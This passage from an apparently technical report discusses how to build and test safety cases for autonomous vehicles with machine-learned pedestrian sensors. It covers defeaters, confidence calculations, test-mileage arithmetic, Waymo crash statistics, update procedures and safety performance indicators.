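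Hobbs described how his employer, BlackBerry QNX, adopted it for an operating system used in safety-critical products. The company had prepared six safety cases for the product between 2010 and 2016, all of which had satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, it asked its engineers to record every doubt about the product's safety and then tried to eliminate each one. This exposed more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. The company could fix some immediately, but for 13 it had to formally ask the certification body for more time.

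One problem concerned static analysis, an automatic check for errors in program code. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they submitted a change for review. When the safety team asked whether they did, the programmers said yes, and a random audit supported this. But when the team asked if anyone could think of a time when the process was not followed, some programmers said colleagues did not always publish new results after revising a change. This had worried them for some time, though it had never seemed serious enough to report.

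Hobbs's account is limited evidence. It comes from the company, and the engineers may have found more in 2018 partly because they put in more effort or looked at an old product afresh. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes. But the problems had not turned up in six earlier cases, and changing the question took very little effort. On the site, a template could replace "Did the trials follow the plan?" with "On which days did the trials depart from the plan, and how?" An engineer can still answer "none", but has to think about particular days first.

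### When to stop looking for doubts

Because a reviewer can always think of another objection, Assurance 2.0 has a stopping rule, which Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility. The team may stop when it has considered all credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Doubts that couldn't change the decision can stay open. For example, the team doesn't need to know whether the sensor can tell a child from an adult if the vehicle stops in the same way for both. It does need to know whether the sensor works in low sun, unless the vehicle doesn't operate in those conditions.

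The rule's weak point is that somebody has to decide which doubts are credible. A team keen to deploy will find few of them credible, so the bias can return at the last step. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, call vigorous and sceptical debate the best defence against confirmation bias. Debate among colleagues with the same deadline is unlikely to be vigorous, so a template should give the final decision on open doubts to someone outside the project.

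Machine learning creates a more basic difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their account mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, and they say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a learned sensor that well. The site's team can get closest to the standard by making the decision depend as little as possible on the sensor. The guard contains no machine learning, so engineers can analyse it fully and use it to support the stronger claim, while claiming only modest reliability for the sensor. This approach fails if the guard relies on the sensor's output being correct.

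### Defeater Cards

A doubt is of little use to a later reviewer who can't tell who raised it, what it applied to or why the team dismissed it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, which they turned into a standard card. Besides an identifier, date and status, the card has six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. The card for the daylight objection might look like this:

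| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | The trials cover daylight only, which affects the sensor claim |
| Why | The claim covers all working hours, and the sensor missed 8 of 400 people at dusk |
| Who | An independent reviewer with experience of testing cameras |
| When | Whenever the light is below the lowest level in the daylight trials |
| Where | The camera and learned sensor, anywhere on the site, including shaded loading bays |
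| How | The guard stops the vehicle below that light level; a lamp shining on the light meter could still make it read too high |

The last entry is important because it records what could go wrong with the remedy. In Gohar and colleagues' example, a drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that the sensors would compensate for each other's errors. In glare or partial cloud, the sensors disagreed, and the drone alternated between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. According to the card, this remedy is not available on every model, and the drone may still miss another aircraft.

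The same card shows why somebody has to read the entries. It describes delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a breach of a two-second requirement. There may be a good explanation, such as other delays that add to the total, but the card does not give one. The two numbers are next to each other, so a reviewer can at least ask about the mismatch.

Gohar and colleagues complain that some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", and the headings on their cards make such an entry look obviously incomplete. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts that it can easily answer and leaves out the serious ones. The cards cannot prevent this. The evidence for the cards so far is two worked case studies and an open collection of 12 more cards. Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how other people use them. The cards are probably most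 useful to the engineers who maintain a safety case after its authors have left.

### Can one number express confidence?

A duty holder may want to know how much confidence the whole argument deserves. The simplest way to calculate this is to multiply the confidence in each sub-claim. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the three sub-claims for the site, and the doubts about them are independent, confidence in all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. If the doubts may be connected, the assessor can get a cautious minimum by adding the doubts and subtracting the total from 100 per cent. Three doubts of 5 per cent add up to 15 per cent, so confidence in all three sub-claims is at least 85 per cent.

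If an argument has 20 sub-claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, multiplying those figures gives only 36 per cent confidence in the whole argument, and adding up the doubts gives a minimum of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends them for general use. The results keep falling towards the top of the argument and hardly depend on its content. A team could also improve its score by leaving out branches.

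The new method takes account of why an argument has several sub-claims. Two checks of the same property can support each other, so confidence may rise instead of falling. For example, suppose field trials and a laboratory test each leave a 10 per cent doubt that the sensor detects crouching people. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both tests are misleading is 1 per cent. If both tests used the same camera in the same light, the same flaw could affect both, and the doubt could stay at 10 per cent. The assessor has to know whether the doubts are independent before combining them.

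In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals and found counterexamples to nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example that the researchers could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for the purpose. One counterexample concerns a method by Ayoub and colleagues, which scores each item of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and remaining uncertainty, then combines the scores up through the argument to the top claim.

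Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. They then supposed that the sufficiency of the evidence for one hazard fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Finally, they kept that lower value but described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard.

| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards with favourable evidence | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 | Acceptable |
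| Evidence for one hazard collapses | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 | Acceptable |
| Same collapse, with 19 hazards described as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 | Unacceptable |

In the second version, a failed proof barely changes the top score because the evidence about other hazards is good. An engineer would investigate that failure before letting anyone near the machine. In the third, dividing the hazards differently reverses the verdict, although the system and the evidence about it are unchanged. How finely to divide hazards is largely a matter of the analyst's taste, so it should not determine whether a system enters service.

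Two of the other counterexamples apply equally to templates. In one method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90 to 86 per cent. Another method rates a record of hazards using questions such as whether a different person checked it and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two incompetent engineers checking each other's work. Every answer could still be yes, because evidence that the engineers were incompetent would count as information about their competence. A template made of such questions would have the same fault even if nobody calculated a score.

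Only two of the 12 proposals came with any empirical support: an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody has shown these methods to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether to deploy a critical system, though they do not claim the underlying probability theory is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that numbers can mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's solution is to check the logic and answer the defeaters before estimating confidence. In the 21-hazard example, the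 failed evidence would stop the argument before anyone calculated a score. They argue that this order, together with the new formulas, protects their method from the known counterexamples. That is an improvement, but it does not show that assessors can supply good probabilities.

A safer use of numbers within a case is to find where more confidence would most strengthen the top claim, so that a team knows where to work next. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026) do this in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*. They also point out that a tree of claims does not show how a single factor can weaken several branches. On the site, low sun would appear under both the sensor and the guard, and a calculation that treated these as separate doubts would make the vehicles look safer than they are.

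Most practitioners seem to judge confidence without a score. The 19 interviewed most often mentioned using peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had doubts about quantitative ones. They also complained of extra work, poor guidance and results that were hard to interpret. For years, BlackBerry QNX prepared a second version of each case as a network of probabilities to convince its own safety engineers, but it stopped when recording doubts proved more useful. Its network method was one of the three for which Graydon and Holloway had found no counterexample, so refutation was not the reason the company dropped it.

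### What the template must contain

To lead a team towards a sound argument, a template needs these parts:

- a side claim for every step, specific enough for somebody to find it false on a particular site
- known defeaters beside the claims they threaten, with space for the team's own
- questions that ask for failures and exceptions, such as the days when a trial departed from its plan
- instructions for answering a defeater with new evidence or a narrower claim, and for finding the other claims that then have to change
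- a record of every serious doubt, including those the team rejected, with the reason and the name of the person who decided
- a search for causes that could weaken several branches at once
- a rule that one unanswered doubt is enough to stop deployment if it could change the decision, however strong the rest of the case is
- a named person outside the project who decides which doubts could change it

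Adelard's templates are strong on defeaters but weaker on side claims. A team that copied their diagrams for the site would have to write many of the side claims itself.

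## Can the evidence actually be produced?

The feasibility criterion of Bloomfield and colleagues covers both the evidence for a claim and the system itself. The site's supplier may already have a sensor and guard that together fail only once in 100,000 encounters, but showing this could take most of a year. More testing may produce the missing evidence, but if no system can meet the claim, the team needs a different claim or design.

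### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of encounters, and one encounter does not affect the next. The chance of n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that has seen no failures can rule out a rate of p or more, with 95 per cent confidence, once that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. The team therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 encounters, which would take 300 days at the site's 1,000 a day.

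One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, or 474 days, and a second raises it to about 630. The system's true failure rate also has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing.

| True failure rate | Chance of 300,000 encounters without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 per cent |
| 1 in 300,000 | 37 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74 per cent |

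A claim about a small group can take longer to test than a stricter claim about everybody. The site has about 50 encounters a day at dusk. If five of those are with visitors, the team needs 600 days to show that the sensor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 visitors at dusk. Volunteers could stage 100 such encounters in an evening and finish in a month, but people who know they are in a test may not behave like visitors.

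Retraining makes this worse, because the count starts again with each new version. Bloomfield and colleagues think carrying over results from an earlier version of a learned component is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain in enough detail what has changed. If the team retrains the sensor every three months, a 300-day test never finishes. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend calculating the data requirements early. A template can enforce this with required fields, beside every numerical claim, for the number of trials and the days they will take.

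### Splitting the claim between sensor and guard

The team could try to avoid the 300 days by testing the parts separately. If the sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the guard fails on 1 in 100 of those misses, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000. If no failures occur, the sensor test needs about 3,000 encounters and the guard test about 300 trials, which together are about a hundredth of the original work.

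The trials, with 10 misses in 10,000 encounters, have not shown that the sensor meets even its own share of the claim, because the true miss rate could still be well above 1 in 1,000.

The multiplication also assumes that the guard works as well on the sensor's misses as it does at other times. Suppose that 10 per cent of the misses happen in low sun, which always defeats the guard too, and that the guard fails on its usual 1 per cent of the rest:

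1/1,000 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 1.09 in 10,000

The combination now fails about every 9 days instead of every 100. Both separate tests could still have gone perfectly if nobody tested the guard in low sun.

Testing the guard on the sensor's real misses would remove the need to assume independence, but the sensor misses only about once a day, so collecting 300 misses would take about 300 days. Splitting the claim saves time only if independence is assumed.

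A shorter test on real misses is still worthwhile. With the shared weakness above, the guard would fail on about 11 per cent of them, so 26 misses would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A month of supervised running, with somebody ready to brake, could therefore reveal a shared weakness of that size if it included some low sun, but it could not establish the 1 in 100 figure.

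Bloomfield and colleagues list insufficient independence between the sensor and the guard as a defeater for their monitor template. They suggest giving the guard a different type of input and a separate computer, or estimating the dependence and allowing for it. They also show why assuming independence is attractive. If five sensors each detected 90 per cent of objects and failed independently, a majority vote would detect 99.1 per cent. Rain might cause scattered errors in some sensors that the others could correct, but if no training image showed a crouching person, all five might miss a visitor who crouches.

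Published results for pedestrian tracking suggest that misses cluster. One of the better trackers in the Adelard report detected 75.6 per cent of people's appearances in single video frames, but it followed 21.9 per cent of people for less than a fifth of their time in view. If its misses were random, it would have detected nearly everyone in most frames. Looking again a moment later helps much less than the single-frame figure suggests, because the tracker often goes on missing the same person.

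### Performance figures for learned sensors

Bloomfield and colleagues collected test results for learned sensors and wrote examples of claims that each result might support. They call the examples "rather speculative". The results date from 2021 or earlier, and newer detectors do better, but the gap between each measurement and its claim is still instructive.

| Example claim | Evidence | Weak point |
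|---|---|---|
| The tracker identifies 80 per cent of pedestrians visible for at least one second | A tracker "lost" 19 per cent of pedestrians in a benchmark | A person counts as lost only if tracked for less than a fifth of the time in view |
| The system identifies 95 per cent of traffic lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60 per cent confidence | A detector with a map of the lights found 96 per cent of red ones within 100 metres | The study gave few details of the conditions |
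| Two cameras together miss 2 per cent of vehicles | Each camera detects 85 per cent | The cameras must fail independently |
| The vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence | 110 disengagements, when a driver or the system ended automated driving, in 1.4 million miles | The American figure for conventional vehicles is about 2 |

If the site's sensor detected 80 per cent of people, it would miss 200 a day, but the safety case is based on it missing only one. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second would also travel 5 metres during the one-second wait. Its stopping distance is 7.5 metres, so the person would have to come into view at least 12.5 metres away.

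The usual scores also measure something different from safety. Two common ones are recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. A detection normally counts as correct if the detector's box overlaps the true box enough, often by half of the area the two cover together. In one study that Bloomfield and colleagues discuss, most false detections of people were errors of position. Such an error could place a visitor just outside the two-metre strip that the site's vehicle treats as its path.

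A detector can perform much worse in a different place. Without its map, the traffic-light detector behind the Vitoria claim had an average precision of 0.85 on German images, 0.51 on American ones and 0.55 on Brazilian ones. (Average precision combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Bloomfield and colleagues therefore expect a team to state where its training and test data come from. They also doubt that results on a general image dataset can support a claim about a particular site, though such results can show that the program runs fast enough.

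These figures also bear on whether the system can be built. In one common design, the sensor can report that it is uncertain, and the vehicle then slows or stops. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, some methods gave a confident wrong answer for fewer than 0.1 per cent of images and a confident right answer for more than 80 per cent. The error rate is similar to the site's target of 1 in 1,000. But the sensor could be uncertain in nearly 20 per cent of cases, and a similar proportion on the site would mean almost 200 stops a day. A template should include the rate of unnecessary stops as well as the rate of misses, because a sensor that always reports uncertainty would make no confident mistakes but would be useless.

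### Adding prior confidence to test results

No single source in that table is strong enough to support a claim about people on the site. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a layered reliability model that combines results on general data with results from development, simulation and the real environment. A claim in each layer states which property the team measured and in which environment, and a confidence calculation connects the layers to the reliability of the finished system. They admit that measurements in different layers are hard to compare and combine.

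One method is conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior belief and updates it as results arrive. A complete prior would give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody could justify. In the conservative version, assessors state only part of the prior, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000,000", and then assume the least favourable complete prior that fits it.

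For the site's combined claim of 1 in 100,000, the least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly 1 in 1,000,000 and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 100,000. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Each encounter without a failure multiplies the odds by about 1.000009, so the team needs about 83,000 such encounters.

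| Belief before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000 | Days of testing without a failure |
|---|---|
| No prior used | 300 |
| 90 per cent | 83 |
| 10 per cent | 571 |

Justified confidence can therefore make an impractical test practical. But a team that states a prior confidence of 90 per cent instead of 10 saves 488 days, which gives it a strong incentive to claim high confidence. A template that allows this method should require separate evidence for the prior and require someone outside the project to approve the prior before testing starts.

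### Estimating reliability from the data and the model

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a method that could supply such a prior. It estimates the probability that a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs such as images, gives the wrong label to the next input it receives in service. The method has four steps:

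1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate how often each cell will come up in service. This distribution is the operational profile.
3. Try many small variations within each cell and count how often the classifier is wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results.

A much coarser version for the site shows why the profile matters. The second pair of columns covers a busy visitor season with the same sensor.

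| Encounter | Misses per 1,000 | Normal share | Misses a day | Visitor season share | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, in plain view | 0.5 | 90 per cent | 0.45 | 86 per cent | 0.43 |
| Partly hidden | 2 | 9 per cent | 0.18 | 9 per cent | 0.18 |
| Crouching | 50 | 1 per cent | 0.50 | 5 per cent | 2.50 |
| Total | | | 1.13 | | 3.11 |

The miss rate nearly triples even though the sensor is the same. A team that collected equal numbers of each kind of image, which is common when training a classifier, would get both totals wrong unless it reweighted the results.

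Dong and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem, in which a program labelled points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate across the cells was 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by frequency raised it to 0.49 per cent, because many points fell near the boundary between the two labels, where mistakes are more likely. On an ordinary test set, the same program had an error rate of 1.8 per cent, nearly four times the weighted estimate.

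Empty cells may explain part of that difference. Many cells contain no labelled example, and for these the method treats as correct the label that the classifier gives most often. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method counts its mistakes as correct answers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a classifier has such regions of failure. A sensor that has never learned to recognise a crouching visitor has this fault, so the method could overrate it.

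The published confidence limit for the same example also needs checking. Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate. Their formula, which uses the square root of the variance, gives about 0.88 per cent. The published limit is correct only if the figure labelled as a variance is a standard deviation. An independent adviser who repeated the calculation would notice the discrepancy, but a duty holder could not be expected to.

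Real images have too many possible cells to examine, so the method compresses the images and samples a limited number of cells. Dong and colleagues applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, and to a physical ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. For the robot, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which includes images altered to mislead the program. Adversarial training is meant to make the program resist small changes, but it also cut the robot's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Testing only robustness would have missed this drop, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of general accuracy can reduce overall reliability.

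The method depends on seven assumptions, including that the data represent the conditions in service and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues call the independence assumption hard to justify in practice. They also cover only classification, not whether the sensor locates a person correctly, tracks them and reports them in time. The method is good for finding which kinds of encounter contribute most to the risk, but it depends too heavily on its assumptions to justify a 90 per cent prior on its own.

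### Simulated encounters

A computer could simulate 300,000 encounters far faster than the site could produce real ones. Bloomfield and colleagues compare four ways of combining real and simulated elements.

| Test | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated surroundings and simulated vehicle hardware | Can repeat dangerous situations cheaply and early | The sensor may behave differently with real images and hardware |
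| Simulated surroundings, real vehicle hardware | Shows how the real computer performs | The images are still artificial, and the vehicle does not move |
| Test track | Gives real images with little risk to outsiders | Harder to control and repeat |
| Real operation | Includes events that nobody planned | Can endanger people, and the causes of failures are hard to trace |

The 3/p rule applies to simulation too, but the result describes only the simulated world. If that world contains no wet camera lens, 300,000 encounters without a failure provide no evidence about wet lenses. Bloomfield and colleagues mention blocky figures, moving trees and pedestrians who walk unrealistically fast, and warn that a sensor trained on such material could learn faulty behaviour.

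The team can test the simulator by reproducing real trials in it. In the dusk trials, the sensor missed 8 people in 400 encounters. If it misses nobody in a simulation of the same 400, the simulator probably doesn't reproduce the camera's view at dusk, and its other dusk results should not count as support for the sensor claim. If it misses about 8, the team has some reason to trust the simulator at dusk, though not yet in rain. Dong and colleagues set similar conditions for relying on simulation: its fidelity must be justified, the scenarios must cover a wide enough range, and at least some real testing must check the results.

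Finding faults takes much less evidence than ruling them out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. They also found previously unknown unsafe situations. At that crash rate, 1,000 miles of representative driving would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one crash. A company can therefore learn quickly that its system is unfit for the road, and should do so before launch.

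### Road mileage, from 2016 to 2026

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The distances for deaths and injuries ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Even on aggressive assumptions, the test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before vehicles went on sale.

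Peter Bishop of Adelard proposed a partial solution in April 2016, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*. He suggested that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people when the car drives itself. By his reading of the same calculations, about a million miles would show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that in a year.

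Waymo has since driven far enough to test several kinds of harm. Its *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The first three human rates in the table are Waymo's benchmarks for the areas where it operates. The human death rate is the American range since 2014 from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). That range includes types of road that Waymo's benchmarks exclude, so the row is only a rough guide.

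| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles without a case needed to match it | Human cases expected in 271.3 million miles | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | about 1,020 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | about 440 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | about 57 | 95 per cent fewer |
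| Death alone | 0.011 to 0.014 | 214 to 273 million | 3 to 4 | No separate figure |

For the first three harms, this is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles do better than the human drivers around them. The vehicles have not yet driven enough miles to show the same for deaths. Even a record with no deaths would only just show that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet that caused 20 per cent fewer deaths would need 5 or 6 billion miles to have an even chance of showing it. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at 4 million that would take over 20 years.

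Independent researchers broadly agree that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared reports of automated-vehicle crashes with police records of human ones for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They first had to remove duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's vehicles had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. Insurance records show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for the general driving population, and 90 per cent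 fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

Results vary more by type of crash and by place. In their journal article *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found a consistent pattern by comparing the mix of crash types. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include other companies, but it does not measure how often their vehicles crash. In the IIHS study, the reduction in reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

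A single city may have too little mileage to show anything about serious harm. Waymo had no crashes with a serious or fatal injury over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, while human drivers would have had about 1.2. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would also have none about 30 per cent of the time. But the same mileage was enough to show significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments.

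Comparisons with human drivers also depend on counting the same thing for both. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo points out that comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the first figure would make an average fleet look much worse than it is. Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways, its cities have little snow, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) adds that the vehicles use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. Evidence from these streets would only weakly support a claim about a snowy rural road.

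This record doesn't remove the difficulty that Kalra and Paddock identified either, because most of the miles came from carrying passengers after launch. Waymo says its crash results are not meant to establish whether the system is safe enough. It makes that judgement through its safety case before releasing new software. The miles also cover years of software changes, so they are better evidence about the company's methods than about the latest version of the software. Other companies can't use Waymo's record as evidence for their own systems, and according to IIHS they do not publish the driverless mileage needed to calculate their own crash rates.

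The site's 20 vehicles drive far too few miles for mileage to show that they are safe. If each covers 30 miles a day, the fleet drives about 219,000 miles a year. To show that it matches Waymo's human benchmark, the fleet would have to run for nearly four years without an injury crash, or 65 years without a serious one. The benchmark also describes city traffic rather than conditions at the site.

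The team has a better chance of producing the evidence if it reduces the number of encounters. Suppose fences and crossing points cut them from 1,000 a day to 100. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then give the same expected number of failures as 1 in 100,000 did before, and the team could test for it with 30,000 staged encounters instead of 300,000. At 500 a day on a separate track, the test would take 60 days, so the team could finish before the next retraining.

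## Does the argument still hold after deployment?

Even if the team finishes its tests before the next retraining, the results apply to one version of the sensor on the site as it was that month. A contractor may then put up a warehouse that shades a loading bay. Staff who have learned that the vehicles always stop may start stepping out in front of them. The site manager may tire of unnecessary stops and have the guard adjusted to react later. None of these changes alters the sensor itself, but each could make the top claim false. A template that covers only the launch omits most of the period when people can get hurt.

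### Adelard's template for change

Adelard's adaptation template rests on three claims:

- The agreed changes are adequate: the team has worked out what each change does to the requirements and the hazards.
- The team implements the changes adequately and deploys them correctly.
- The change infrastructure is adequate: people and procedures are in place to handle both sudden faults and slow changes, such as new laws.

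Suppose the team retrains the sensor to recognise crouching visitors, and the new version takes 0.2 seconds longer to process each image. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle travels another metre before braking, so the required detection distance rises from 7.5 metres to 8.5. An impact assessment under the first claim should catch this. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a change to a learned component may also call for extra protection in the guards.

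For the second claim, they expect regression tests, which check that the new version still does what the old one did. They also suggest a phased roll-out. If two of the 20 vehicles get the new sensor, those two meet about 100 people a day between them. The old sensor would miss one of those people every ten days. A new sensor ten times worse would miss one a day, and the team would probably notice within a week. One only twice as bad could go unnoticed for months. The team also has to show that vehicles with the old and new sensors are safe together during the roll-out.

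The third claim can be repeated indefinitely, because the procedures for change may themselves need changing, and so may the procedures for changing them. Bloomfield and colleagues stop after one round.

They also tell teams to weigh the risk of updating against the risk of not updating. If the current sensor misses a crouching person every two days, a three-month approval process means about 45 more misses. That is a reason to make approval faster, but not to skip the regression tests.

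A defeater in the template that matters particularly for learned sensors is that nobody may be able to trace a change in the sensor to a particular requirement. The suggested remedy is more testing, but Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this may not be enough. Their worked example removes the doubt about conventional parts but leaves open the doubt about changes to machine learning.

The other defeater is that changes may come too often for the process to keep up. The proposed remedy is to rely on the guard to monitor performance, and to agree in advance how far certain settings may move. Such limits work for a setting like the light level at which the guard stops a vehicle, because anyone can see which direction is safer, but they work badly for retraining, which alters a whole network at once.

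### Updates sent over the air

Carmakers increasingly update vehicle software wirelessly, so owners don't have to visit a dealer, but no technician checks the installation. Chowdhury mentions an update to an entertainment system that made the display in front of the driver restart repeatedly and flash bright purple.

He extended his template to cover such updates. It already followed ISO 26262 and the cybersecurity guide SAE J3061. The safety branch must show that the installation followed the procedure and created no new hazard. For the security branch, he drew a diagram of how data would flow under Uptane, a published design for secure vehicle updates. He then used a Microsoft tool to list the threats and remedies, and wrote the remedies into the template as acceptance criteria.

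One criterion was that the vehicle must encrypt or sign its messages to the manufacturer. A sample implementation of Uptane failed it. The car's main computer asked the manufacturer's server for the current time in plain, unsigned text, along with a random number from each of the car's smaller computers. An attacker who could intercept the messages could exploit this in four steps:

1. The attacker removes all the random numbers from the request, so the main computer ignores the reply.
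2. The main computer sends its next request without any random numbers.
3. The attacker inserts some of the numbers removed earlier. The main computer now accepts the reply and passes it on.
4. Only the smaller computers whose numbers are in the reply accept the new time.

If a manufacturer programmed each computer in a car to check for a recent time before installing an update, some would install it and others would not, so the car could end up running incompatible versions. Signing the request fixes this.

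Chowdhury presents this as a benefit of setting acceptance criteria before looking at the evidence, and it is a fair example. But the Microsoft tool identified the threat, and a security team could have used that tool without a template. The template added a condition that somebody had to compare with the code. The study covers one sample program and had no comparison group. On the site, the same kind of criterion could require proof that a vehicle will not start with a new sensor and an old guard that have never been tested together.

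### Safety performance indicators

A correct update can still perform badly in service. The standard UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which each tie a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains that evidence supports a claim and usually predates the assessment, whereas an SPI detects situations in which the claim might be false.

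Lagging SPIs count harm and other failures of the whole system, such as crashes and near misses. Leading SPIs measure problems deeper in the system that may come before harm, such as a rising rate of sensor faults. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging SPIs alone.

| | On the site | Claim | Use or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 10 misses in 10,000 trial encounters | Sensor claim | Supports the claim before launch |
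| Leading SPI | More than 15 missed people in a week | Sensor claim | The team stops the vehicles and reassesses the sensor |
| Lagging SPI | Any contact between a vehicle and a person | Top claim | The operator grounds the fleet until it knows the cause |

If an update raised the misses from one a day to five, the vehicles could miss 35 people before a weekly count showed the change. The team could also set a daily limit of four misses. If misses are independent, a sensor that still missed one person a day on average would exceed that limit about once in nine months, while one that missed five a day would exceed it within about two days on average. The response could be milder than grounding the fleet. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes responses ranging from lower speeds to closing off areas and, in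 an extreme case, grounding every vehicle.

Counting the misses is harder than setting the limit, because a sensor that fails to detect somebody does not record the failure. If the 20 vehicles each run for ten hours a day, they produce 200 hours of video daily, more than anyone will watch. A slower and more powerful program could search the recordings afterwards, and a person could check what it finds. But if neither program recognises a crouching visitor, the miss is not counted and the indicator stays green.

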